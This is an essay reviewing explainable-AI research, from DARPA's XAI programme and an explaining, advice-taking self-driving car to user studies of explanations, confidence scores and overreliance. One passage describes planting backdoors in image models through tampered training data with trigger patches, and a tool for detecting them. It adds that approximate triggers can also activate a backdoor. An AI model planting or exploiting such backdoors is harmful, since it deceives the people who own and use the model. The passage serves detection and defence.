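Gunning and Aha wrote in 2019 that SRI's explanations "substantially improve user task performance" in initial studies, but they did not give the size of the improvement. A reader can't tell whether users went from, say, 60% correct to 80% or only to 64%.

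According to the retrospective, no single explanation suits everyone. A doctor, for example, would justify a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a medical review board. The most effective teams combined computer scientists with psychologists or specialists in human-computer interaction. After four years of work on the problem, researchers still lacked well-established measures of whether an explanation works. These judgements deserve some weight because they come from people who watched all eleven projects closely, but the programme ran no experiments to test them.

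### What DARPA did not foresee

DARPA also asked the psychology team for a computational model of explanation, which the team could not complete. This was to be software that predicted how well a given explanation would work. A developer could use it to compare 50 designs in an afternoon and run experiments only on the best two. Gunning scheduled delivery for two years into the programme, after which the psychology team would check the model's predictions against the results of the other eleven teams.

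In its February 2018 budget documents, DARPA expected delivery of the predictive model in fiscal 2019. A year later, it planned to refine the model in 2019 and show in 2020 that its predictions had improved. By 2021, the programme's managers conceded in their retrospective that the model had been "a bridge too far". The team delivered descriptive models instead, such as the chain from explanation to mental model to appropriate trust. Researchers can use these to decide what to measure, but not to predict whether a heat map will help a tired radiologist more than a list of examples. A predictive model would have been harder to check anyway after the programme dropped the common problems, because results from eleven unrelated tasks are a poor test of general predictions.

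The programme also found less of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability than DARPA had expected. The best-documented exception comes from Boston University, a partner in Berkeley's team. In *Guided Zoom*, Bargal, Zunino and colleagues (2018) used an explanation technique to improve a neural network that tells apart very similar birds, dogs and aircraft. They started from the fact that such a network often ranks the right answer second or third. With dog breeds, its first choice was right 86.9% of the time, but its top five included the right breed 98.9% of the time.

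Guided Zoom checks the evidence for each leading candidate. First, the researchers took training images that the network had classified correctly and used a heat map to find the spot that contributed most to the correct answer. They cut out a patch around it, covered the spot with a black square and looked for the next most important one. For one bird, this gave the head, then the tail, then the right wing. They then trained a second network to identify the species from such patches alone.

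Given a new photograph, the original network lists its top three or five species, and the system cuts out the patches that most support each one. The second network rates how well those patches match the species. The final score gives a weight of 0.4 to the original network's answer and weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to the ratings of three successive patches. In one case, the original network's top answer was a yellow-throated vireo, but the patches supported the correct answer, a yellow-breasted chat.

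| Images | Original network | With Guided Zoom (top three candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% |

The method cut the network's errors on birds by about 15%, and checking five candidates instead of three raised accuracy to 85.4%. When Bargal and colleagues applied the method to a stronger network that already got 86.5% of the birds right, accuracy rose to 87.6% with three candidates and 87.7% with five. The simpler network probably gained more partly because it had more errors to correct.

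These are real improvements with exact figures, which few of the programme's other results provide. But they don't show that a system can become both more accurate and easier to understand, because Guided Zoom adds a second opaque network to the first and no user looks at the heat maps. The programme's managers suggest that explainability can help accuracy because training a system to produce explanations gives it extra guidance, which leads it to learn better internal representations. That doesn't quite fit Guided Zoom, which leaves the original network unchanged and corrects its answers afterwards. In a smaller example, the Rutgers team rewrote the last step of its X-ray network so that Bayesian Teaching could work with it, and accuracy was 90%, against 86% for the original.

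Explanation methods also proved useful in computer security. An attacker who can tamper with a model's training data can plant a backdoor, which makes the model give a wrong answer when a particular trigger, such as a coloured patch, appears in an image. The model works normally without the trigger, so its owner may see nothing unusual in ordinary tests. Carnegie Mellon built an interactive tool for finding such models, and the programme worked on the problem with TrojAI, a project of the US intelligence agencies' research arm.

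A person using the tool has it make small changes to images until the suspect model misclassifies them. In a tampered model, those changes tend to bring out colours or shapes that resemble the hidden trigger. The person then cuts out a likely pattern, pastes it onto other images and checks whether the model fails on them too. According to Turek, a person with the tool did better than the automated detectors available in September 2020. The team also found that an approximate trigger can set off the backdoor, so people other than the original attacker could exploit a tampered model. The slides give no detection rates, and they compare a person with the tool to software alone, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from the person.

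Work like this widened the programme's intended audience for explanations. The 2016 call concentrated on end users who have to act on an AI system's output. By 2021, Turek's slides also included developers, who use explanations to find faults and refine a system, and regulators, who need to know whether its decisions meet legal requirements. The software DARPA collected from the teams is publicly available on a site called XAITK, and developers can use it to examine their own models. A developer can tell that such a tool has worked when it exposes a fault they can reproduce, which is much easier to test than whether an analyst's trust has become more appropriate.

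## A self-driving car that explains itself and takes advice

DARPA's claim that taking advice raises trust "significantly beyond explanations alone" rests on the Berkeley team's work. Turek calls advisable systems the "dual" of explainable ones, because they take in reasons from people and change their behaviour accordingly. Turek also says advice makes the car safer, and cites two Berkeley papers. The car in the first paper (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) explained its driving but could not take advice, so the claim about trust depends on a small experiment in the second, *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2020).

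### From description to steering

Many experimental driving networks learn by copying human drivers from video, relying on whatever best predicts the driver's next move. In *Grounding Human-to-Vehicle Advice for Self-driving Vehicles*, Kim, Misu and colleagues (2019) found that such networks neglected pedestrians because traffic lights and intersections were better predictors. They therefore let people tell the car what to look for. They distinguished advice, such as "there is a pedestrian crossing", from direct commands, which are risky when the passenger is not watching the road. However, their method required someone to give the advice during the drive.

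The 2020 system learns general rules beforehand, so the passenger can stay silent. It works in four steps:

1. A vision network divides the camera image into road, cars, pedestrians and other objects.
2. A second network writes a sentence about what matters in the scene, such as "the road is wet".
3. A third network turns that sentence into an action command, such as "slow down".
4. The controller combines the command with the image, gives some regions more weight than others, and predicts the car's position at half-second intervals over the next three seconds. Other software converts this path into steering, braking and acceleration.

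The third step introduces the rules. Kim and colleagues took them from dashcam videos that online workers had annotated with what the driver did and why, as a driving instructor might. A typical pair is "the car slows down" and "because it is approaching an intersection". Kim and colleagues trained the second network on the reasons and the third to get from the reason to the action. The rules therefore came from descriptions of other people's driving rather than from the car's own user.

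The user can see the sentence, the command and a heat map of the image regions that the network weighted most heavily. In the 2018 car, the network chose how to drive and then produced an explanation to fit. In the 2020 car, the text comes first and helps determine the driving, so it is less likely to be a made-up justification. The explanation is still incomplete because the controller also uses the image directly.

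Learning the rules brought the car's predicted path closer to the one the human driver took. With the current speed as an input, the median error was 1.35 metres for a version that took only simple navigation commands and 0.81 metres for the version that learned the rules. The better vision network reduced it further, to 0.65 metres. Without the speed input, the rules made much less difference (2.28 metres against 2.14). These tests used recorded video rather than live driving, so they are weak support for Turek's claim about safety.

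### Twenty judges and a simulator

For the trust experiment, Kim and colleagues moved the system into Carla, a driving simulator, and tried it in three situations: a red light, a red light in heavy rain, and a stop marking. The car failed to stop in the second and third. It failed less often when they gave it the advice "the light is red" or "there is a stop sign".

This advice described the scene at that moment rather than giving a rule, and it replaced the sentence the car would otherwise have written at the second step. The advice helped, so the car had evidently learned to connect red lights with stopping but had missed this one in the rain. The advice did not retrain the network, so the car would presumably miss the next red light in heavy rain too, unless someone pointed it out.

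Twenty people judged the system and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. There were three conditions:

- **Behaviour only:** judges saw how the car drove.
- **With explanations:** judges also saw the heat maps and the written explanations.
- **With explanations and advice:** judges saw the car's behaviour and explanations both before and after it received advice.

Explanations improved trust "slightly", in the paper's wording, and seeing the car accept advice improved it "significantly". The responses are shown in a bar chart, and the main text includes no average scores or named statistical test. There were so few judges that each person accounts for at least 5% of the answers in a condition.

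A larger study would help, but the journal version, *Toward explainable and advisable model for self-driving cars* (2021), does not seem to contain one. Its abstract describes an evaluation on the dashcam videos. The paper came out in December, five months after Turek's slides, so the claim in the slides cannot have been based on it.

### Advice or better driving?

A bigger problem than the small sample is that the advice changed two things at once. Judges in the third condition saw that the car accepts instructions, and they also saw it stop at a red light it had previously run. Most people would trust the car more after seeing it drive better, whatever had caused the improvement. When asked how far the system had improved with the advice, the judges acknowledged that it had, although the wording of the question invited that answer.

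Testing whether advice or better driving raised trust would take at least one more group, who saw the same improvement without any advice. Suppose trust averaged 2.5 for the car that runs the red light, 3.8 after engineers had quietly repaired the fault, and 4.0 when the car stopped because of advice. Kim and colleagues' design would make the whole 1.5-point gain look like an effect of advice, although 1.3 points came from better driving. Another group could see a competent car take advice unrelated to competence, such as the 2019 paper's example of a request to drive gently because a passenger gets carsick.

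It is also unclear whether the judges should have trusted the car more. A passenger who has to tell the car that the light is red is doing a safety driver's job. Someone who understood this might reasonably trust the car less in heavy rain, at least when nobody is supervising it. The single trust question could not detect this. The experiment also did not measure reliance, because the judges never had to decide when to take over. The paper describes "showing users an example" of the car taking advice, so the judges seem not to have given any themselves.

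### The appeal of having some control

Better evidence that people value control over an algorithm for its own sake comes from outside driving. It starts from a problem that any car would face after a visible failure. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, and often choose the human even when they have seen the algorithm do better.

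*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three studies in which the same researchers looked for ways to overcome this problem. Participants had a financial incentive to forecast well and chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. The preference held even when the researchers severely restricted how much participants could change.

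That last result is the most relevant to the Berkeley car. A very small adjustment can hardly make a forecast much more accurate, so participants were probably attracted by control itself rather than better performance. The studies also measured what participants chose to use, which is closer to reliance than a trust rating is. But a forecaster knows exactly what adjusting a number will do, while a passenger who advises a car can't be sure the network will interpret the sentence correctly, perhaps with only a second or two to spare.

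One small driving experiment did offer control over a car that was supposed to need no help. In *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology (Avgousti, 2025), 36 people each took three virtual-reality rides. Most ranked the ride with both control buttons and explanations as the least uncomfortable, and both rides with buttons ranked as less uncomfortable than the one without. This fits the idea that control is reassuring even when it does not improve the driving. The evidence on trust is weaker. Participants who spoke well of the buttons reported higher trust, but people who already trusted the car may have been more positive about everything in it. Whether the explanations were spoken or written made no significant difference to trust.

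### Wrong explanations, identical driving

In the Berkeley experiment, the driving improved along with the advice. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by keeping the driving the same and varying only the explanation. Its 232 participants watched simulated drives of 10 to 30 seconds, all correct and lawful. Each participant saw nine situations three times, with a different explanation each time. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." A second version gave the wrong reason, a cyclist, and a third also got the action wrong: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

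| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong reason and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

The wrong explanations lowered every rating, including confidence in the car's driving, even though the driving had not changed. This may be a sensible reaction, though Kaufman and colleagues call it surprising. A car that reports a cyclist where there is a pedestrian gives its passenger a reason to doubt its perception, and 20 seconds of good driving is not much evidence to the contrary. Participants also seem to have considered what the error could have led to, since confidence was a further 0.45 points lower when the stated action would have caused a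 crash if carried out.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much such errors would matter on an ordinary journey. Participants watched the same clip with three different explanations and could check each one against the road in front of them, so the errors were hard to miss. Their general trust in autonomous vehicles was about the same before and after the experiment. Every version included an explanation, so the results show that wrong explanations are worse than right ones, but not whether right ones are better than none. Even with accurate explanations, participants favoured taking control in nearly two-thirds of their answers.

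### Stopping for the wrong reason

An accurate explanation can also reduce trust, sometimes rightly. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024; published in *Nature* in September 2026), Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues tested explanations on a real robotaxi built by Motional. They inserted a network, CW-Net, into the software that plans the car's path. CW-Net converts the planner's internal calculations into concepts such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle", and the last stage of the planner must choose a path using those concepts. The dashboard displays the same concepts. CW-Net reduced driving performance by less than 1%, according to Tomov (2026) in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*.

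On a private track, the car kept stopping for a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. But the display gave "close to cyclist" a low value, so the driver became more cautious. Later analysis showed that this caution was justified. The car's sensors had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner was not set up to use that information and had chosen paths that would have led to a collision. A separate emergency system was doing the braking. In another test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the operator blamed the cone. The display indicated a stopped vehicle, though there was none, and the car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone.

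In the Berkeley experiment, judges' trust went up when they saw a car stop after someone had told it about the light. The cyclist case is almost the reverse, because the car stopped without any help and the explanation gave the driver a good reason to trust it less.

These are individual cases from a test track, but the larger studies took place online. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that one study involved nine Motional experts and 30 other people, and the other analysed data from 99 participants. The second study compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering, which is a stronger test than a comparison with a blank screen. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the explanations significantly improved people's predictions of what the car would do.

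Predicting the car's behaviour tests understanding, but it does not show that a driver would take over at the right moment or that there would be fewer crashes. The concept network also makes its own classification errors. Drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display, which an engineer reviewing a test run has but a driver approaching a cyclist may not.

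## Several kinds of explanation tested side by side

The driving experiments can't show whether a different kind of explanation would have served the same passengers better. Testing that requires keeping the task and the AI the same and varying only the explanation. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, did this at the Georgia Institute of Technology with 286 people recruited online, comparing seven kinds of explanation and a control group that saw none.

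### Seven explanations for common-sense questions

Each participant read 14 short descriptions of people and answered a multiple-choice question about each. In one, Jamie likes to hike in cool weather without insects or heavy rain, and her allergies flare up when flowers bloom. The question asked for the best season for her. A virtual assistant, pictured as a small robot, suggested an answer to each question and was wrong on 5 of the 14. After each question, participants saw the right answer and their running score.

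The researchers wrote the suggestions and explanations by hand instead of using a real AI, so poor software didn't put any format at a disadvantage. When a suggestion was wrong, its explanation supported the wrong answer.

At the end, participants filled in the 12-statement trust questionnaire by Jian, Bisantz and Drury, and another on how kind, friendly and intelligent the assistant seemed. They also rated 30 statements about explainability from 1 to 7, for a total between 30 and 210. Many of the statements, such as "I understood the agent's reasoning", drew on earlier questionnaires. The researchers recorded how often participants chose the suggested answer, how many questions they got right and how long they took.

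The table gives the average scores, with invented examples for Jamie's question.

| Explanation | Example | Explainability | Stated trust | Social competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | "Without her allergies, the answer would be spring" | 177 | 64.7 | 39.1 |
| Similar cases | Three earlier questions with their answers | 172 | 66.2 | 39.5 |
| Written reason | "Jamie is allergic to flowers" | 170 | 63.5 | 37.2 |
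| Feature attribution | A relevance score for each detail | 167 | 61.8 | 36.9 |
| Expert vote | "85% of experts agreed on this answer" | 166 | 60.5 | 35.2 |
| Decision tree | A flow chart with three true-or-false checks | 164 | 61.0 | 36.8 |
| None | | 158 | 63.1 | 37.4 |
| Probability scores | 85%, 10%, 5% and 0% for the four seasons | 145 | 61.3 | 37.8 |

Only counterfactuals scored significantly higher on explainability than no explanation. Probability scores did significantly worse than every other kind of explanation, including the expert vote, which gave the same top percentage in a sentence. The gap between probability scores and the expert vote was 21 points, compared with 13 between counterfactuals and decision trees, so how an explanation is presented may matter as much as its kind. However, the expert-vote sentence also implied that human experts backed the answer.

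However, the explainability scores are hard to interpret. People who saw no explanations still averaged 158, well above the midpoint of 120, even though many of the statements they rated were about "the explanations". They may have been rating how sensible the assistant seemed.

Stated trust did not differ significantly between any two groups, and four of the seven kinds of explanation averaged below the control. The largest gap, between similar cases and the expert vote, was a little over half a standard deviation. With about 36 people per group and 28 pairs to compare, an experiment would usually fail to detect a real difference of that size. The result is evidence against large effects on trust but not against modest ones.

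The kind of explanation also made no significant difference to what people did. The groups were similar in how often they accepted right advice, how often they accepted wrong advice, how many questions they got right, and how long they took.

Silva and colleagues still conclude that explainability improves trust and performance, based on correlations. Participants who gave higher explainability scores also reported more trust (ρ = 0.56) and did slightly better on the questions (ρ = 0.15). But a generous rater will give high marks on both questionnaires. Participants had also watched their scores build up, so those who had done well had a reason to rate the assistant highly. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is a better test of whether explanations cause higher trust or accuracy, and it found no effect on either.

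Participants also rated how much they agreed with each suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, people shown decision trees leaned towards agreement (+11 on average), while people shown feature attributions or written reasons leaned against it (−14 for both). But the decision-tree group did not accept wrong advice significantly more often. The analysis of these ratings treated about 1,400 answers as if each came from a different person, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

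### Explanations with a clue to the error

The wrong suggestions came with explanations that fitted them, so participants had little chance of using the explanation to spot the error. Members of the same team changed this in a driving simulator study, *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025). Thirty people directed a car through a city with roadblocks, and at each junction an assistant suggested a turn and gave a reason. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and their explanations included an irrelevant factor, such as the weather. The researchers had taught participants to look out for such factors.

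Each participant used written explanations, images with highlighted regions, and decision trees on different trips. People accepted wrong advice less often with written explanations than with highlighted images (p = 0.002), and they liked the written ones best. They liked decision trees least and took longest to read them. But after a mistake, people using a tree were less likely to make another one straight away. Silva and colleagues suggest that a tree makes it easier to see why the last decision was wrong.

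Participants did not perform best with the format they preferred. In a follow-up with 60 people, the researchers tested software that chose the format for each user. People accepted more wrong advice when the software considered only their preferences than when it also considered their past mistakes (p = 0.02). The version that considered both did not differ significantly from giving everyone written explanations, though the groups were small.

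These results depend on the planted clue. The experiment shows how easily people find a known warning sign in each format, and a word like "weather" is easy to notice in a sentence. Errors in real systems rarely come with such a clear sign.

### A single value or an interval

Counterfactuals did well on explainability in the 2022 experiment but didn't change people's decisions. Each one described a single alternative, and a range might be more useful. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* compared the two in an experiment where 236 online participants estimated the prices of Dutch houses. They saw either the AI's prediction alone or the prediction with feature attributions, single-value counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals.

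The counterfactuals described changes that would have lowered the model's valuation of the house by €50,000. For a house of 120 square metres, a single-value counterfactual might be "if the living area had been 100 square metres". An interval version might be "if the living area had been between 95 and 105 square metres".

The experiment had three stages:

1. For 20 houses, participants saw the AI's prediction and any explanation, then gave their own estimate. They learned the true price afterwards.
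2. For another 20, they saw only the house's details and estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction.
3. For 30 more, they chose whether to make the estimate themselves or leave it to the AI. Smaller errors gave them a better chance of winning a £50 gift card. In half of these cases, three of the house's ten details were hidden.

People shown interval counterfactuals made significantly smaller errors than the control group in the first stage and chose the AI significantly more often in the third. Neither of the other explanations had a significant effect on either measure. When some details were hidden, interval counterfactuals no longer had an advantage, because every group left most of the estimates to the AI.

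The researchers' claim that these results "clearly show the superiority of interval explanations" is unsupported, because the three explanation groups did not differ significantly from one another. In the first stage, intervals reduced errors by about 0.16 standard deviations compared with the control, single values by 0.12 and feature attributions by 0.10. Intervals may be better than single values, but the experiment has not established that.

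There is good reason to expect intervals to be better than single values. As in the earlier loan example, a single value leaves the user guessing whether nearby values would have the same effect. An interval covers every value in the range and, if several features change, every combination of values within their ranges. The user can therefore see that the prediction does not depend on one exact figure.

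The second stage should have revealed this extra knowledge, but the interval group guessed the AI's predictions no better than the others. A simpler possible explanation for their smaller errors in the first stage is that they stayed closer to the AI's figure while it was on the screen. The experiment is therefore better evidence that intervals increase reliance than that they improve understanding.

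The additional reliance probably reduced errors on average, since participants tended to make larger errors when they estimated prices themselves than when they let the AI do it. But the researchers did not vary the AI's accuracy, so they could not test whether people knew when to overrule it. In the third stage, participants chose between themselves and the AI without seeing its prediction, so they had little basis for judging whether it was wrong about a particular house. Their greater reliance could simply reflect a better general opinion of the AI.

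### Counterfactuals in the loan experiment

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, 288 lay participants judged loan applications. Participants rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than feature attributions, whereas in the 2022 experiment counterfactuals had the highest explainability score. The difference may come from how the counterfactuals were displayed. Silva and colleagues had written a short statement about one alternative, while the loan participants saw three alternative applicants, each described by eleven features, with the changed values highlighted.

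The researchers had expected feature attributions to produce the most accurate decisions, but neither feature attributions (p = 0.035) nor counterfactuals (p = 0.015) met the 0.01 threshold they had set in advance to allow for several tests. In a follow-up analysis, they report that counterfactuals increased reliance when the AI was right. Judging by their accuracy figures, though, counterfactuals seem to have helped people mainly when the AI was wrong, which would be more valuable. Counterfactuals had a positive coefficient of 0.87, but a further −0.84 applied when the AI was right, almost cancelling the benefit. Confirming either interpretation would take a new experiment.

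The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer effect on decisions than the kind of explanation did.

| The AI's recommendation | Share of participants who accepted it |
|---|---|
| Right, high confidence (two cases) | 85% and 90% |
| Right, low confidence (three cases) | 44%, 56% and 71% |
| Wrong, high confidence (two cases) | 73% and 85% |
| Wrong, low confidence (one case) | 72% |

Participants were more likely to accept a wrong recommendation made with high confidence than a right one made with low confidence. Confidence may not be the only cause, because the applications that misled the AI may have looked just as convincing to people. Still, none of the explanations came close to solving overreliance.

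The same researchers later combined part of the loan data with data from a job-screening task, covering 242 people. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compared feature attributions with rules or summaries of how the model works in general. When the AI was right, people with feature attributions had 46% higher odds of making the correct decision, though they may simply have followed the AI more often.

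When the AI was wrong and unsure, feature attributions reduced overreliance among users who get less enjoyment from effortful thinking and increased it among those who get more. This finding comes from only 133 decisions and was barely significant (p = 0.041). If it holds up, a ranking of explanations that is right on average could still be wrong for many users.

### How far a ranking carries over

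Random assignment can show that one explanation worked better than another for a particular group of people on a particular task, but not that one kind is better in general, partly because every experiment tests a specific design. A bank that reads that counterfactual explanations did best in an experiment still doesn't know whether its own display resembles the one tested.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) argue in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* that an explanation's score is meaningful only when compared with the alternatives, including no explanation, for a stated purpose. One of their examples is an experiment by Warren and colleagues that used explanations to teach people about blood alcohol levels. People trained with counterfactual explanations later answered 63.6% of the test questions correctly, compared with 61.4% for causal explanations and 59.0% for the control group. With differences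 this small, the ranking could easily change in another sample.

Counterfactuals did less well at helping rejected applicants, though researchers have often recommended them for this purpose. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* reports three experiments from 2025 in which Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos had participants act as career counsellors for students an algorithm had rejected for internships. The counsellors chose courses for the students to take before reapplying. Some saw a counterfactual, while others saw reason codes, a list of the factors that had counted most in the rejection.

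A single counterfactual and reason codes led to similar success rates. But the algorithm had no information about when the college offered each course. When the courses in the counterfactual fitted the timetable badly, students whose counsellors followed it were accepted later than students whose counsellors had reason codes. A counterfactual recommends one route, and a counsellor who focuses on it may overlook a faster one. Showing two counterfactuals produced more successful applications than reason codes did, but acceptance was still slower when the timetable was unfavourable. Participants liked reason codes least in every experiment, so choosing an explanation by their preferences would have ruled out the one that got students accepted soonest.

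## Highlighted words and visible weights: when explanations fail to reveal errors

An explanation should be most useful when the AI is wrong, because bad reasons should reveal a bad answer. DARPA's closing slides list this among their findings, and several early experiments seemed to support it, since people made better decisions when an AI explained its answers. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in those experiments was much better at the task than the people it advised. In Lai and Tan's test with fake hotel reviews, for example, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone would have scored 87.0%, so following it more often would have raised their scores.

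### Reviews and law-school questions

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI and the participants would do about equally well. Some participants judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, some did the same with book reviews, and others answered questions from the LSAT, a reasoning test for US law school applicants. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online and, after screening, had about 100 in each group. Participants learned after each question whether they had been right. Those judging reviews earned an extra bonus for getting more than 90% right, so they could not earn it by copying the AI, which got 84%.

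One group worked without the AI. Another saw the AI's answer and its confidence, such as 62.7%. The remaining groups saw the answer, the confidence and an explanation, which took one of three forms:

- reasons for the AI's answer
- reasons for its answer and for its second choice
- reasons for its answer, with reasons for the second choice added only when the AI was unsure

For the reviews, LIME chose which words to highlight as reasons, except in an extra group, which saw phrases picked by a researcher. For the LSAT, a researcher drew on a test-preparation book to write a sentence or two supporting each option.

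| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per person | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| AI's accuracy alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| People's accuracy alone, in a pilot | 87% | 85% | 67% |
| Relative gain over people alone from the AI's answer and confidence | about 9% | 2.2% | 20.1% |
| Further change from adding reasons for the AI's answer | Not significant (p = 0.24) | Not significant (p = 0.22) | Not significant (p = 0.64) |

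In all three tasks, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than either people or the AI alone. On beer reviews, they averaged 89%, compared with 82% for the group without an AI. No kind of explanation significantly improved on these results. People who saw reasons for the AI's answer, for example, averaged 88% on beer reviews.

The averages combine two opposite changes. On beer reviews and the LSAT, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Because a beer review has only two possible labels, people must have accepted more of both the right and the wrong advice on that task. On book reviews, explanations also helped when the AI was wrong, making people 5% more accurate in those cases than the confidence score alone did.

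These splits rest on very few questions. Everyone in a review task saw the same 50 reviews, and the AI was wrong on eight of them. It was wrong on seven of the LSAT questions. A different eight reviews might have produced a different pattern, as the contrast between the beer and book results suggests.

Participants were no more accurate with the researcher's phrases, which were better explanations, than with LIME's, but they liked the researcher's more. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the researcher's phrases found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues coded participants' descriptions of how they had worked. Of the 138 people who mentioned using the explanations, only 17 described using them to check the AI's reasoning, while 29 had used them to read faster.

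The results apply to explanations added to a confidence score, when people get feedback after every question. They don't show whether highlighted words would help someone who saw only the answer. The LSAT explanations were also an unusually severe test, because the researcher had written a plausible argument for each wrong option.

The experiment is out of date as a measure of AI. It used versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and the researchers found no software that could write a reasonable explanation of an LSAT answer. Current language models do so easily and get far more of the questions right. These advances make it harder to pair people with an equally skilled AI on such tasks, but they don't make people better at resisting a good argument for a wrong answer.

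### A confidence score instead of reasons

A confidence score is a model's estimate of the probability that its answer is right. It gives no reasons, but it can help a user find errors. In the beer task, the AI's confidence was below about 89% on 25 of the 50 reviews, and those 25 included seven of its eight errors. A participant who accepted the AI's answers on the other 25 reviews would get 24 right. If she judged the less certain ones herself, with the 82% accuracy of people working alone, she would average 89% overall, the same as the group that saw confidence scores. This illustrates how a confidence score alone can improve accuracy, though the match may be a coincidence, since people probably found the uncertain reviews harder too.

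*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) compared confidence scores with feature attributions. Participants guessed whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year, using eight facts such as age, occupation and education. Beside each fact, they saw how many in ten people who shared it earned that much. After 20 practice cases with feedback, each participant judged 40 more, answering alone and then deciding whether to switch to the AI's answer. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of AI confidence between 50% and 100%, so the AI was often unsure.

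Participants who saw the AI's confidence switched to its answer more often when the score was above 80%, but not when it was lower. Participants who saw no score switched about equally often at every confidence level. So did those who saw feature attributions, drawn as bars showing how far each fact pushed the prediction up or down. The researchers had hoped that the bars would look evenly balanced when the AI was unsure, and that this would make people more cautious.

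Only nine people saw the bars, too few to rule out a moderate benefit, and Zhang and colleagues tested them in a separate experiment from the comparison groups. The groups that saw a confidence score or nothing were just as small, yet the score still had a clear effect, so that effect must have been large.

But confidence scores did not make the final decisions more accurate. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI did better than participants at every confidence level. Suppose the AI gets 55 of 100 cases right when it is least confident, and a participant would get 50. If she overrules it on all of them, she gets five fewer right. Knowing when an adviser is likely to be wrong helps only people who can do better on those cases or pass them to someone who can.

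Users also need confidence scores that match the AI's accuracy. RoBERTa's scores were a poor measure of its accuracy until Bansal and colleagues adjusted them using the model's record on other reviews. Even accurate scores don't help users spot errors the AI makes with high confidence. In the loan experiment described earlier, most participants accepted wrong recommendations when the AI was confident.

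People do not rely entirely on the scores. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a model's stated confidence influenced whether people thought its answers were correct, but its observed accuracy had more influence on whether they accepted them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants' confidence in their own decisions averaged about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was certain and 5.6 when it was not, regardless of which explanation they saw, if any.

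However, the question-answering study *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that the AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched to its answer, while explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. So the case for preferring confidence scores to explanations is strongest when the explanations are feature attributions, and weaker when they give reasons that a user can compare with the question.

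### Flats with too many bathrooms

A transparent model should make errors easier to catch than highlighted words do, because the user can see the whole calculation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018; final version 2021). Participants estimated the prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model that multiplied each input by a fixed weight and summed the results. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

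Some participants used a model with two inputs, number of bathrooms and floor area, and others used one with eight. Half of each group could see the model's weights. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat. For all but one flat, everyone also saw the same predicted price, so only the presentation of the model differed.

For each flat in the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own price. People who could see the weights of the two-input model guessed its predictions far more accurately than any other group. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-input model with hidden weights (p = 0.5). Following the model more closely would have made their prices for ordinary flats more accurate, because the model was more accurate on those flats than the people adjusting its predictions.

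The researchers then showed them flats that the model was bound to overprice. One was an invented 726-square-foot flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000 to the model's price. People who could see the weights could work out what had inflated the price, yet they stayed closer to it than people who couldn't see them (p = 0.003).

| Experiment | People recruited | What was different | Effect of visible weights on correcting the price of the three-bathroom flat |
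|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Corrected less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Corrected less |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimates for every flat before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | No guessing of the model's prediction | Corrected less |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointing out the unusual layout | No significant difference |

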